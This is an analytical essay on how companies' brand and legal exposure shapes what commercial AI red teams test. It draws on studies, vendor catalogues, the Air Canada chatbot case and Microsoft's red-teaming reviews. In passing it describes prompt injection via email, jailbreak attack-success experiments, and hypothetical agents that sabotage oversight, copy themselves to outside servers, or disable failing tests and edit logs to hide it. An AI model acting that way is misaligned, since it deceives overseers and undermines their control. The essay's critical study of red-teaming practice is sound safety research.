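# How brand and legal risk shape what commercial AI red teams look for

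## What commercial red teams are and whose losses they guard against

Red teaming an AI system means deliberately attacking or provoking it to find its failures before they cause harm. Testers might try to talk a shop's chatbot into insulting a customer, trick an AI agent into leaking a password, or set up a situation in which a model could gain something by lying to the people who supervise it. A commercial red team is paid by a company that builds or deploys the system, whether the testers are employees or come from an outside firm.

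Companies pay for red teaming because a failure that a tester finds in private is cheaper than one that a journalist or a plaintiff's lawyer finds in public. Part of the cost is brand risk, the loss a company expects from publicity about what its AI said or did. The rest is liability, the legal duty to pay for harm, usually after a court finds negligence or a defective product. But a failure can harm everyone else far more than it harms the company. The suspicion is that if companies set testing budgets by their own expected losses, testers will spend their time on replies that would look bad in a screenshot and neglect AI that quietly deceives its overseers or sabotages its work. There are more ordinary explanations for the same pattern, and some evidence that it is weaker than the suspicion implies.

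### From war games to chatbots

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the "red" in "red team" to a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for its own forces and red for the enemy. During the Cold War the RAND Corporation, a research institute, ran simulations for the US government in which red stood for the Soviet Union. In the 1980s the US National Security Agency brought the idea to computing, using teams that attacked classified systems to find their weak points. The practice then spread to commercial cybersecurity, and AI companies later borrowed the term. In 2023 more than 2,000 volunteers attacked leading chatbots at DEF CON, a hacker conference.

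Before anyone can red-team a chatbot, somebody has to decide which replies count as failures. Client and tester rarely have to argue about this in a network test, because an intruder either gets in or doesn't. In *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge*, Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues (2024) point out that AI companies readily admit their models will produce harmful content but seldom explain how they decide what counts as harmful. They add that each company's version of red teaming varies with its priorities and its "brand". All four authors work at Microsoft Research, but they used no internal information and ran no study for the essay, so this is an informed observation, not a measurement. Majumdar and colleagues make the related complaint that AI red teams mostly look for flaws in a model already built, whereas military red teams questioned the plan itself, including its assumptions.

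### Who pays, and how the work runs

The company that commissions a red team may be a developer, which trains the model, or a deployer, which puts someone else's model into its own product. An airline that builds a customer-service bot on a rented model is a deployer. The testers may be employees, outside experts, crowd workers on piece rates or a specialist firm. Forrester's *How To Build AI Red Teams That Actually Work*, a 2025 advice piece from a market-research company, gives prices from $25,000 for basic automated testing to $200,000 for a full assessment. It also suggests that security managers argue for the budget with the line "Preventing embarrassment protects brand reputation." The buyer normally chooses the target, or as the testing firm SecureLayer7 puts it, "Client writes the objective."

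That objective determines the scope, which is the written list of systems, failure types and methods that the red team must cover. The *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety* (2025), from Japan's AI Safety Institute, divides an engagement into fifteen steps. The product's managers find the budget and, if they lack staff, hire outsiders. The red team writes risk scenarios (what could go wrong in the product), turns them into attack scenarios (how someone could make it go wrong), runs the attacks and keeps records.

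Then a person or another AI model judges the responses. A common summary figure is the attack success rate, the share of attacks that draw a response the judge counts as harmful. The red team writes up what it found. The managers check the draft for factual errors, write the final report themselves, and plan fixes "to address business risks and other factors". Afterwards the team may attack again to see whether the fixes work.

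The company whose product is being tested controls both the budget and the final report. This isn't sinister, since the company can also repair the product, but it lets concern about the company's own losses influence the testing at several points. The testers' instructions also matter, and they vary widely. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 exercises and methods and found time limits ranging from thirty minutes to two weeks.

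Outsiders see little of this work. For a major model, they usually get a system card, the report a developer publishes with the model to describe its tests and their results. CSET, a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University, stressed in 2025 that red teaming can prove a weakness exists but cannot prove that none does. A clean result therefore means less than it seems to, and it gives readers no information about anything outside the tests' scope.

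### Four kinds of failure

The most familiar losses come from bad outputs, such as when a chatbot insults a customer or invents a refund rule. Gillespie and colleagues note that Air Canada lost a case in 2024 over a false claim by its support chatbot. An output is embarrassing if it damages the company's reputation once people see it, whether or not it causes serious harm.

An image generator that produces sexual pictures of a real person without her consent embarrasses its maker and may also wreck her life. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives this case as its example of a market failure, because the victim suffers psychological and social harm that the company does not. A red team that looks for such images to protect the brand is still doing valuable work.

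Security breaches are closer to the older cybersecurity meaning of red teaming. For example, an attacker hides an instruction in an email, and an AI assistant that reads the email forwards private files to the attacker. Help with misuse is different because the system does what its user wants, but the user intends harm. For example, a model gives a novice working steps for making a poison.

In an alignment-relevant failure, the AI pursues something its developers and users did not intend, such as deceiving overseers, seeking power or sabotaging work. For example, a company's coding agent, told to repair a program, might switch off the tests the program keeps failing and then edit the log to hide this. No customer would have seen anything offensive, and there may be no outside attacker.

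People use the word "deception" both for a chatbot that misleads a customer by stating a false refund rule and for a coding agent that misleads its overseers about what it is doing. A company can test thoroughly for false statements to customers and learn almost nothing about whether its AI would mislead its overseers.

### The incentive argument as arithmetic

The numbers in this example are invented. Failure A is an offensive reply that goes viral. It has a 20% chance of happening each year and would cost $2 million. The company would bear all of that, so the private loss (what the failure costs the company) equals the social loss (what it costs everyone). Failure B is an agent that sabotages the systems meant to oversee it. It has a 0.1% chance of happening each year and would cost society $10 billion. The company could pay at most $500 million of that, and a court would hold it responsible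 30% of the time. A round of testing halves the chance of whichever failure it targets.

| | A: offensive reply | B: sabotaged oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Chance per year | 20% | 0.1% |
| Loss to society | $2 million | $10 billion |
| Most the company can lose | $2 million | $500 million |
| Chance that the loss reaches the company | 100% | 30% |
| Yearly value of testing to society | $200,000 | $5 million |
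| Yearly value of testing to the company | $200,000 | $75,000 |

The last figure, $75,000, is half of 0.1%, times 30%, times $500 million. If each test costs $100,000, the company buys the one for offensive replies and skips the one for sabotage, even though the sabotage test would be worth fifty times its price to society.

A test that ruled out sabotage entirely would be worth $150,000 a year to the company. That would justify paying $100,000 for it, but the company would gain more by halving the chance of the offensive reply. Society should prefer the sabotage test unless it is nearly useless, because even lowering the chance of sabotage from 0.1% to 0.098% would be worth $200,000 to society.

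The company's ranking would flip if the chance of courts holding it responsible rose above 80%. If they were certain to do so, testing for sabotage would be worth $250,000 to the company. On this argument, whether companies neglect rare disasters depends on a few quantities that courts, insurers and legislators can change.

### What drives the gap

In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) separates accidents that harm a company's customers from accidents that harm strangers. Customers who learn that a product is dangerous can leave or demand a lower price, so the market punishes the company even if nobody sues. Strangers buy nothing from the company, so they can't punish it this way. Trout's example of a large accident that harms strangers is a model that copies itself to outside servers during testing and commits major cybercrimes. Trout works for an AI insurance company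 and argues for compulsory insurance, which calls for some caution, but this part of the argument rests on an older literature about accidents in general. According to that literature, companies whose products are close substitutes may compete so hard on safety that they take more care than is worthwhile. A company might then spend too much on protecting its customers from rude chatbots and too little on protecting everybody else.

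A company is judgment-proof if it cannot pay the full damages for a harm, so the threat of damages does not fully deter it. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) imagined an electric utility with assets of $100 million and a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses. The utility would treat such a disaster as a $100 million loss, because it has no more to lose. In the invented example of sabotage testing, the limit on what the company can lose weakens its incentive to test more than the doubt about blame does. Without that limit, and with the 30% figure for blame unchanged, testing would be worth $1.5 million to the company.

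The real ceiling varies by company. Using 2025 finances, Trout judged that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could survive a $20 billion bill, that startups such as Mistral and Cohere probably could not, and that OpenAI and Anthropic might need investors to put in more money. Those finances are well out of date. Even in 2025, Trout thought other distortions mattered more than insolvency for the biggest developers.

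A company's expected liability also falls when harm is hard to attribute to it. Economists long grouped injurers who cannot pay with injurers who cannot be identified, but *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, by Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, proposed treating them separately. With AI, there are often too many possible culprits, since responsibility is spread across the developer, the deployer and the user. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that harms are also hard to trace to particular design choices, partly because companies do not publish everything about how they manage risk.

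Delay also reduces how much a loss counts, though less obviously. At a discount rate of 10% a year, a bill due in ten years counts for about 39 cents on the dollar today. That alone would cut the $250,000 to roughly $96,000 and make the offensive reply rank first again.

Under a negligence rule, a company pays only if it took less care than a reasonable company would have, and courts ask, among other things, whether it could have foreseen the kind of harm that occurred. Shavell showed that this rule strengthens the incentive to take care, because enough care removes liability altogether instead of merely making an accident less likely. In the example, a company that could escape all liability by testing for sabotage would gain $150,000 instead of $75,000. But it would escape liability only if courts regarded such testing as part of reasonable care. Failures that have already been in the newspapers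 are easier to foresee than novel ones, so negligence law probably encourages companies to test for the kinds of failure that have recently caused scandals.

### Duller explanations

Testers may find embarrassing outputs because they are easy to find. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) studied six early exercises on systems such as GPT-4, Bing Chat and Claude. They found that crowd workers with 30 to 50 minutes per task kept returning to the same topics because those topics yielded harmful replies quickly, and harder risks could go completely untested. Experts with more time explored other risks in more depth.

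The same study also gives the incentive argument some support. It warned that an internal team may never recommend blocking a release because of its conflicting interests, while an external team lacks the power to block one. All six exercises found problems, but none led a company to withhold the model. The study concluded that offering red teaming as the answer to every risk came close to "security theater". Its findings date from January 2024 and rest only on public documents.

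Their survey of 104 research papers may be more telling. Of these, 69 dealt only with risks where people disagree about what counts as harm, the standard example being hate speech. Just 19 dealt only with risks that everyone would reject, such as leaks of private data. The papers leaned towards offensive content even though many came from academics with no brand to protect, rather than from company researchers.

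A sensible division of labour could also produce the pattern. An airline should check how a rented model handles refunds and treats customers, and leave deeper tendencies, such as whether the model schemes against its makers, to the developer, who can test once for everybody. This works only if the developer has reason to do its share. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models one developer selling access to several competing deployers. The developer chooses how much to spend on safety and bargains with each deployer over fees, and then the deployers add safety work of their own. Accidents cost the deployers money directly, and competition generally pushes them to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's joint profit. The developer may spend too little because its fees do not capture the whole benefit, so a division of labour that looks sensible can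 still leave the developer's part underfunded. Tsoy's model covers everyday errors and leaves out catastrophes, so it does not establish whether developers would also spend too little on preventing sabotage.

Some evidence is hard to explain by brand risk alone. Gillespie and colleagues complained that a lot of red teaming focuses on "ungrounded, existential risks" at the expense of present harms. *International AI Safety Report 2026* compares twelve developers' safety frameworks, nearly all of which cover biological or chemical weapons, while intimate imagery gets less emphasis. According to CSET, national security concerns drove earlier testing for weapons risks, so the pressure may have come more from governments than from customers. Only three of the twelve frameworks, those of Google DeepMind, xAI and Naver, list misalignment or loss of control by name. Frameworks are promises, though,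 and red teams may spend their time on other risks.

Different evidence would favour each explanation. If brand and legal risk shape what red teams look for, the scope of testing should change when a company's exposure changes, such as after a lawsuit or a change in insurance terms, even if the failure is no easier to test for than before. If convenience shapes it, academics and government testers should focus on the same failures, and that focus should weaken once someone publishes an easy, reliable test for AI that misleads its overseers. If developers and deployers are dividing the work effectively, developers should be running thorough alignment tests, and deployers should be able to see results good enough to rely on. A failure that each side assumed the other was checking for would be evidence against this last explanation.

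Companies may also believe that sabotage is less likely than in the hypothetical example. This is hard to test because an incident that changes their estimate will usually raise their legal exposure at about the same time.

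## How instructions change what a red team finds

If a company's fears shape red teaming, they probably do so mainly through scope, so their effect depends on how much a change of scope changes the findings. The effect may be small, since good testers could find the same failures whatever their instructions. Feffer and colleagues reviewed 228 exercises and methods as groundwork for an experiment on this question. This work followed up a 2024 critique, by some of the same researchers, of red teaming's lack of agreed structure.

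### What varies between exercises

The review covered 38 exercises with human testers and 190 automated methods, in which an AI model usually writes the attacks. It sorted the differences between instructions into thirteen dimensions. Four concern the text of the instructions: how narrowly it names a risk, how long it is, whether it gives examples and whether it defines harm. The other nine are the testers' expertise, the system under attack, the rules of conduct, the tester's role, the method of judging results, the report format, the limits on time and queries, whether testers work at the same time, and incentives.

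Red-team instructions vary widely. One set asked people to "make the AI behave badly", while others listed categories of harm with criteria for each. Human testers often get rules against causing damage, but AI attackers are commonly told in their prompts that no law or ethical standard applies to them.

The "incentives" dimension covers testers' rewards, but not the brand or legal risk of the company that commissions the work. One exercise paid participants $38, and another paid cybersecurity professionals $2,000 for ten hours' work. The experiment left out pay because it used AI attackers, which aren't paid.

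### The experiment

Feffer and colleagues started with five real sets of instructions for human testers, from Anthropic, Meta, the South Korean university KAIST, the security firm Gray Swan and the UK's AI Security Institute. They used a small AI model, GLM-4.7-Flash, to rewrite each set for three types of harm (autonomy, physical and psychological) at three levels of detail, which produced 45 sets. For physical harm, the vaguest version named only "physical harm", the middle one named loss of life, and the most detailed added step-by-step instructions for making the poison ricin.

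The same small model wrote 100 attacks from each set. It then improved them with PAIR, a published method in which the attacker keeps revising a prompt based on the target's responses. Across five open-weight target models, this made 22,500 attempts, of which 20,812 produced usable responses. Another model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, scored each response from 1 to 10 for harmful compliance, and a score of 6 or more counted as a success.

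| Attack success rate, by harm named | Least detail | Middle level | Most detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 19.2% | 18.9% | 15.3% |
| Physical | 14.6% | 13.1% | 12.5% |
| Psychological | 20.7% | 16.0% | 22.7% |
| All three | 18.3% | 16.1% | 17.3% |

More detailed instructions didn't reliably raise the attacker's success rate. They lowered it for autonomy and physical harm, while for psychological harm the most detailed instructions did best. The researchers attribute the drops to precise instructions leading the attacker to attempt what the target is most heavily guarded against. On GLM-5.2, the largest of the five targets, attacks for physical harm succeeded 13.9% of the time with the vaguest instructions and about 5% of the time with either of the more specific ones. If this pattern holds generally, a client could get a reassuringly low success rate by naming the worst danger in its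 instructions.

Other features of the instructions also affected the success rate. It was 21.7% with examples and 14.4% without. It was 15.1% when the instructions defined harm and 18.7% when they didn't. Short and long instructions had higher success rates (18.0% and 19.2%) than medium-length ones (14.9%).

These last results are weaker evidence than the table, because the researchers assigned only the harm and the level of detail, while examples and definitions came with the original templates. Only two of the five templates had examples, so the "effect of examples" comes from comparing two organisations' instructions with three others'. Any other difference between those instructions could explain it.

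### How much the choice of harm matters

To compare these influences, Feffer and colleagues used a generalised linear mixed model, a form of regression for data that fall into groups. It predicts whether each attack succeeds from the instruction's level of detail, length, examples and definitions. It also gives each target model, each harm and each template its own starting point, above or below the average. If the starting points for the three harms lie far apart, the choice of harm has a large effect on whether attacks succeed.

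The statistical model uses odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. A typical difference between harms (one standard deviation) multiplied the odds of success by about 1.24, and a typical difference between target models multiplied them by about 1.31. These differences would raise a success rate of 17%, which is close to the experiment's average, to about 20% and 21% respectively. Both shifts are small, but success varied almost as much between harms as between target models, even though people usually read an attack success rate as a fact about the model.

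The similarity is fragile, though. Three harms and five models are very few from which to estimate a typical step. When the researchers added a proprietary frontier model as a sixth target, the figure for target models rose from 1.31 to about 5.7, because that model was much harder to break. So the choice of harm matters about as much as the choice of model only among the five open models.

The effects of the wording held up better. Detail, examples and definitions still made a detectable difference on the frontier model alone, although length did not. In another run, where a frontier model both rewrote the instructions and produced the attacks, detail and length had clear effects. Examples and definitions had clear effects only after the researchers stopped giving each template its own baseline in the analysis. Without those baselines, any difference between templates can be mistaken for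 an effect of examples or definitions.

The main results also depend on one attacker and one AI judge, and the researchers accept that a different judge could have produced completely different success rates. Instructions clearly matter, but even with all the starting points included, the statistical model explained only about a tenth of the variation in outcomes, so other factors mostly decide whether a particular attack works.

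### Coverage as a decision

Feffer and colleagues conclude that the design of a red-teaming exercise largely determines what it covers. If naming a different harm changes the success rate, a low rate for some harm is partly a result of the instructions. They add that an exercise "cannot certify the absence of harms it never prescribed", and want companies to publish their instructions, or at least describe them along the thirteen dimensions.

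The point about unnamed harms is sound, but it rests more on logic than on the experiment, which counted successful attacks but not how often each kind of harm turned up. The published sample prompts suggest that the attacker strayed a good deal from its instructions. When instructed about copyright, it asked how to make LSD and also requested the first page of the US Constitution, which is not under copyright. Naming a harm seems to steer the search without restricting it to that harm. A red team may therefore find an unnamed harm by luck, but failing to find one doesn't rule it out.

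### "Autonomy harm" is not power-seeking

The term "autonomy harm" comes from *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues, 2024), where it means that people or organisations lose the ability or right to make decisions and control their identity or output. Its subtypes include impersonation and loss of copyright. The term can be mistaken for an alignment-relevant failure in which an AI acts too independently.

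The two more detailed versions of the experiment's autonomy instructions were about copyright. The most detailed one asked for a long passage from Neal Stephenson's novel *Snow Crash*. Some of the vaguest versions produced prompts closer to the other meaning of autonomy, an AI seeking power. One prompt asked the chatbot to play a paranoid security guard who won't let the user post anything online without approval. But a chatbot that played along would be doing what the user asked rather than seeking power.

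The experiment therefore doesn't show whether better instructions would help testers catch an AI that misleads its overseers. Scope might matter even more for finding that behavior, because testers usually have to set up a situation in which the model could gain from deception, and few people would do that by accident.

Abercrombie and colleagues built their taxonomy from a repository of more than 1,500 incidents and issues, compiled from media, legal and research reports, and deliberately kept it to near-term harms. Volunteers did the work without technology-company funding, so brand risk can't easily explain why none of the nine types of harm is devoted to an AI deceiving its overseers. A list compiled from past reports will favour failures that people have already reported, and any red team that borrows the list takes on the same bias.

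### The pull of what is easy to measure

In *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) write that red teaming tends to cover risks that are easy to measure, fit regulations or have caused public controversy. This claim fits the argument that brand and legal risk shape red teaming, but it comes from their review of earlier work, not from their own results.

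The study consisted of 22 interviews with people who make or reuse red-teaming datasets, which are collections of prompts designed to provoke bad responses. Fifteen were PhD students and only three came from industry. One participant's work was meant to check whether models complied with the EU's AI Act, and a couple became interested in red teaming after seeing users post online about manipulating chatbots. These few cases give little support to the claims about regulation and controversy.

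There is much better evidence that ease of measurement shapes what red teams look for. Ten participants reused existing datasets, along with their definitions of harm. One chose a dataset because earlier papers had used it, which made results comparable. Nineteen of the 22 participants studied single exchanges, although some pointed out that longer conversations can draw out failures that a single question misses. One preferred prompts about illegal activity, calling them the most important and "most straightforward", to prompts about fake news about celebrities, which a manager worried about the brand might have chosen.

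Red teams might neglect sabotage because it takes more work to judge than offensive text, even if they had no fear of bad headlines. A classifier can score thousands of offensive replies in an afternoon, but to judge whether a coding agent has sabotaged a project, somebody may have to follow a long task and work out what the agent was trying to do.

Academics may share the companies' focus partly because they borrow the companies' definitions, which makes the similarity weaker evidence against the idea that brand risk shapes what companies look for. One participant in these interviews used OpenAI's moderation tool and Llama Guard, Meta's safety classifier, to select prompts.

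Companies also affect outside research by controlling access. One participant's lab lost its access to OpenAI's models after its red-teaming work broke the terms of use. Feffer and colleagues asked several companies for permission to attack their closed models, got no reply, and left those models alone.

### Who writes the scope

*Organization Matters* (Ren, Cheon and Li, 2025) provides more direct evidence on companies. It is based on interviews with 17 people in China, including in-house testers, contractors and university researchers. A tester at a social media company worked from a list of keywords divided among four colleagues, who discussed only the keywords assigned to them. An outside expert who tested a government chatbot received four to five thousand sensitive terms, compiled by government agencies and monitoring firms, and was asked to check whether the chatbot would repeat them.

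An engineer at an e-commerce platform said the company expected regulators to overlook it as long as somebody else was worse, so on compliance "we'll aim to be the second least." Legal risk affected testing here by setting a minimum, which the company saw little reason to exceed.

Managers sometimes limited the attacks as well. Two contractors said their bosses wanted the defending team to win. In one case, the testers found a way into a weather-forecasting system that the defenders could not close, and the leadership ordered the testers to stop. Most interviewees said red teaming began only after the software was built, when a serious finding is expensive to act on. That gives managers a reason to discourage deep criticism even if no outsider would hear of it.

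These interviews show managers and regulators setting the scope of red teaming, which the experiment could not show. However, the sample was small, more than half of the interviewees had less than a year's experience, and China is a special case because of its lists of sensitive terms. The study also excluded people whose work did not concern harm to users, so the interviews can't show how companies weigh offensive content against sabotage by the AI itself.

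None of this separates the effect of fearing bad publicity or lawsuits from the other pressures on a scope. Researchers could test this directly by giving managers the same product with different accounts of the company's legal exposure and comparing the scopes they write.

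## Tests of deployed products: vendors' lists and Microsoft's review of 100 products

Companies rarely publish the scopes they give their red teams, but firms that sell testing publish catalogues of the tests they offer. These catalogues don't show which tests buyers run or how much they spend on each.

### Four catalogues, sorted

Palo Alto Networks, a cybersecurity company, sells automated red teaming under the name Prisma AIRS. cdot65's *Running Red Team Scans*, a guide to the product's command-line tool, lists 24 attack categories, plus four published security frameworks that a buyer can test against. The testing firm Mindgard, in *What is AI Red Teaming?* (2026), matches its service to ten risks on a list from OWASP, a non-profit that tracks software security flaws. Promptfoo's *Red Team Plugins* describes 157 tests in an open-source tool that OpenAI now owns. Microsoft's *Assess Agentic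 Risks with the AI Red Teaming Agent* (2025) describes seven checks offered to customers who build products on its Foundry platform.

The table sorts each test by the harm its description implies. A false, offensive or discriminatory answer is a bad output. Lost data, stolen access or an outsider taking control is a security breach. Helping a user do something illegal or dangerous is misuse. Alignment-relevant failures are hard to recognise from a one-line description, so the fourth column includes any test in which the AI oversteps its instructions or permissions, unless this is described as the result of commands planted by an outsider. That rule is generous, because an AI can overstep by mistake. The last column holds attack techniques, bundles of other tests, ready-made prompt collections and blank templates.

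| | Bad outputs | Security breaches | Help with misuse | AI oversteps | Unsorted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Palo Alto Networks (24) | 9 | 5 | 6 | 0 | 4 |
| Mindgard (10) | 1 | 8 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Promptfoo (157) | 63 | 43 | 19 | 15 | 17 |
| Microsoft Foundry (7) | 4 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

Another reader would probably move a dozen or more of Promptfoo's tests between the first three columns. For example, reproducing a copyrighted text could be classified as a bad output or as help with misuse.

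Palo Alto's list fits the suspicion about brand risk best. It has four categories for brand reputation alone and none for an AI that oversteps without an attacker. Promptfoo's list fits much less well. Eleven of the 15 tests in its fourth column are for coding agents, and they check whether an agent escapes its sandbox, reads secrets outside its task or plants changes that leak data later. One, called "verifier sabotage", checks whether an agent weakens a program's tests instead of fixing the program. That covers part of the earlier example, in which a coding agent switches off failing tests and edits the log to hide it, but none of the coding-agent tests checks for the edited log.

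Promptfoo lists its tests for "excessive agency" and "goal misalignment" under brand, next to a test for praising competitors, so anyone who counted only headings would wrongly conclude that the tool neglects both. The "goal misalignment" test covers less than its name suggests, though. It checks whether a model recognises that a measurable target can differ from the real aim, and a model could recognise this while still pursuing the wrong target itself.

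### What vendors tell buyers to fear

Palo Alto Networks added the brand category in January 2026. In its release notes, the company gave the reason as "public relations challenges or regulatory scrutiny", and that same month it introduced reports for executives to use in board presentations. The accompanying sales post, *Prevent Your AI from Becoming a Brand Liability* (2026), describes three staged failures. In the first, a tester posing as an internal auditor got a company's AI to state falsely that the company had knowingly ignored safety problems to protect its profits. Palo Alto warned that such an answer could create "discoverable records", meaning documents that an opponent in a lawsuit could demand. In the second, an AI defended an invented policy of discriminatory hiring, and in the third, an AI criticized its own company and recommended a competitor.

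A vendor is unlikely to state the brand and legal motive more plainly than this. But this is a sales pitch, so it shows what the vendor thinks will persuade buyers, which may differ from what the vendor tests.

Buyers can also write their own tests and decide what counts as a failure. In cdot65's sample run, the buyer wanted a chatbot to avoid discussing Pokémon. The tool recorded one of the 230 attacks as a "threat", a parent's request for advice on buying a Pikachu toy.

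Other vendors use real incidents to sell their services. In *What AI Red Teaming Looks Like Outside the Lab*, an article for the testing firm Alice, Vorbrich and Berger (2026) cite three: a model that produced antisemitic content, after which a chief executive resigned within 24 hours; a breach of a recruitment chatbot that exposed tens of millions of applicants' records; and the death of a 14-year-old after months of conversations with a chatbot. They add that every company in the past year's AI security headlines already had a red-teaming programme, a claim that favours Alice because it sells a different kind of programme. Two of the incidents involve harmful outputs and the third is a security breach. None involves an AI deceiving its overseers or sabotaging its work, so a buyer who used these incidents to decide what to test would have no reason to include either.

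### What the Air Canada chatbot cost

The best-known case of a company paying for its chatbot's answer involved very little money. In November 2022, after a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It said customers who had already travelled could claim the reduction within 90 days, but it linked to the airline's policy page, which ruled out claims after travel. Air Canada refused the refund, and Moffatt took the dispute to a small-claims body in British Columbia.

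In that ruling, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation. A seller is liable on this ground if it doesn't take reasonable care to ensure its statements are accurate and a customer reasonably relies on them and loses money. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission", held that the chatbot was part of the website, and saw no reason why customers should check one page against another. It ordered the airline to pay C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

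Air Canada would have to lose about forty such cases to match US$25,000, the lowest price Forrester gives for automated testing. Publicity was presumably the larger cost. Business Law Today, a legal magazine, pointed to coverage in the *Washington Post*, but nobody knows what that coverage cost the airline, if anything.

The case is also weaker evidence about AI than its fame suggests. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked, and the law firm McMillan noted in *A Word of Caution* that it might not have used AI. Moffatt consulted it some weeks before ChatGPT was released. The legal point still applies to AI chatbots, because the tribunal put the duty of care on the company that ran the website, whatever the technology behind it. Deployers therefore have a reason to test for false statements to customers, which testers can do easily by comparing the chatbot's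 answers with the published policy.

### A hired tester's report from Singapore

Catalogues and lawsuits don't show what a client and a tester choose to test. Singapore's AI Verify Foundation publishes reports from a "sandbox" in which outside firms test companies' AI products. One of them, *Job Matching with Personalised Insights* (2026), covers a feature on the SEEK group's recruitment site JobStreet. The feature compares a job seeker's profile with a job advertisement, then writes an explanation of how well they match and advice on applying. The testing firm AIDX spent 40 workdays on the project and SEEK spent four.

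The four risks came from SEEK's internal governance process: false statements, undesirable content, vulnerability to hostile prompts, and bias. According to the report, false statements could lead candidates to pursue unsuitable jobs, hostile prompts could expose other candidates' data, and bias would break fair-employment guidelines. The only reason the report gives for including undesirable content, which covers discriminatory or harmful text and leaks of personal data, is damage to "SEEK's reputation and public image".

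Concern for reputation does not seem to have determined how the testing effort was divided. AIDX generated about 5,000 profiles to test for bias, changing details such as race or gender to see whether the feature's answer changed. It used 1,000 profiles to test for false statements and one profile for each harmful or hostile prompt. But bias in hiring is also a legal and reputational problem, so we can't tell from these numbers how far SEEK was acting out of concern for candidates rather than for itself.

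The test did not cover the component that decides which candidates see the feature, or bias by age, nationality, marital status or disability. SEEK, rather than AIDX, fed the test cases into the feature and sent back the answers as files. The published report explains how AIDX calculated each score but doesn't give the scores, so outsiders can use it to judge the test's design but not the product.

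The report includes a useful warning that crashes and timeouts can block a harmful request by accident, so developers can't tell whether the system refused or failed. The "alignment trade-off" it describes is only that strict safeguards made the feature less helpful. Nobody tested for sabotage or for an AI misleading its overseers, which seems reasonable for a feature that writes short explanations and controls no tools.

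### Microsoft's first hundred products

A single report can't show whether these choices are typical. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes the work of Microsoft's in-house red team, which had run more than 80 operations on over 100 products by October 2024. Product teams fix the weaknesses that the red team finds.

The threat model in Microsoft's review has five parts: the system under test, the actor the testers imitate, the actor's methods, the weakness that lets those methods work, and the impact. Suppose an AI assistant (the system) summarises a user's email. A scammer (the actor) sends the user a message with a hidden instruction (the method). The assistant can't reliably tell instructions from data (the weakness), so it shows the user a malicious link that could install malware (the impact).

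The actor in Microsoft's threat model is always a person, either an attacker or an ordinary user who triggers a failure without meaning to. The AI is never treated as an actor with aims of its own. Impacts are divided into security and safety. Security impacts include stolen data and passwords. Safety impacts are illegal and harmful content, such as hate speech or encouragement of self-harm, in categories that the team defines with Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI. An agent's sabotage of a project would have to be classed as a security impact, under data manipulation.

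Most of the eight lessons are about method. Testers should begin with what a system can do and where people will use it, because the same model is more dangerous when summarising medical records than when helping with fiction. Simple tricks often work as well as mathematically optimised attacks. Red teaming should look for new kinds of harm, which standard benchmarks can't measure. Automated tools such as PyRIT, which the team built and made open source, help testers cover more risks, but people still have to judge specialist, cultural and emotional questions. Language models worsen old security problems and add new ones. The work never ends, so the practical aim is to make attacks cost more than attackers would gain from them.

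In their sixth lesson, Bullwinkel and colleagues report that harmful content is common but "subjective and difficult to measure", whereas testers can usually reproduce an ordinary security flaw and judge its severity. Microsoft's team worked mainly on application security in 2021, then turned increasingly to harmful content. It would have had less reason to do so if it had chosen its priorities for convenience. Brand risk would explain the shift, but so would the team's own account that these harms turned up more often as Microsoft put models into more products.

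| Case study | Actor | Kind of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions written on an image get a model to help with illegal acts | Hostile user | Misuse |
| A model with a synthetic voice runs scam calls | Scammer | Misuse |
| A chatbot answers people who are grieving or considering self-harm | Distressed user | Bad output |
| An image generator chooses the genders of bosses and secretaries | Ordinary user | Bad output |
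| A doctored video file gives access to internal systems | Hostile user | Security breach |

None of the five cases is an alignment-relevant failure. The scam system deceives the scammer's victims, as the scammer instructed it to. The video flaw came from an outdated piece of video software and had little to do with AI. That flaw also fits poorly with the idea that red teams look for embarrassing screenshots, as do the conversations with distressed users. The team was working with experts in psychology and medicine to draw up guidelines for those conversations.

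Bullwinkel and colleagues wanted red teams to concentrate on "harms that are likely to occur in the real world". This is probably sensible for most products, but a team that ranks risks this way can neglect rare disasters as thoroughly as one concerned with the brand. In the invented example of the offensive reply and the sabotaged oversight, the reply was 200 times more likely, but the expected yearly loss to society from sabotage was 25 times larger. A team that ranked the two by likelihood would test for the reply first, even if it ignored the company's reputation.

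Deception by the AI itself comes up only at the end of the paper, where Bullwinkel and colleagues ask how testers should probe for dangerous capabilities "such as persuasion, deception, and replication". One of the most experienced corporate red teams listed this as an open research question in January 2025.

### What Microsoft added for agents

Three months later the same red team published *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems* (Bryan, Severi and colleagues, 2025), a list of 27 ways AI agents can fail. The list separates security failures from safety failures, and failures unique to agents from those that other AI systems share. Bryan and colleagues define "agent misalignment" in terms close to those of an alignment-relevant failure, but they list it as an effect of failures rather than as one of the 27, and they trace it either to an attack or to flaws in the data or model. They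 also left out problems that an agent inherits from its underlying model, unless the agent's design adds something new. A tester who works through the list will therefore look for ways an attacker could misdirect an agent, but will have much less guidance on an agent that goes wrong because of how its developer trained the model.

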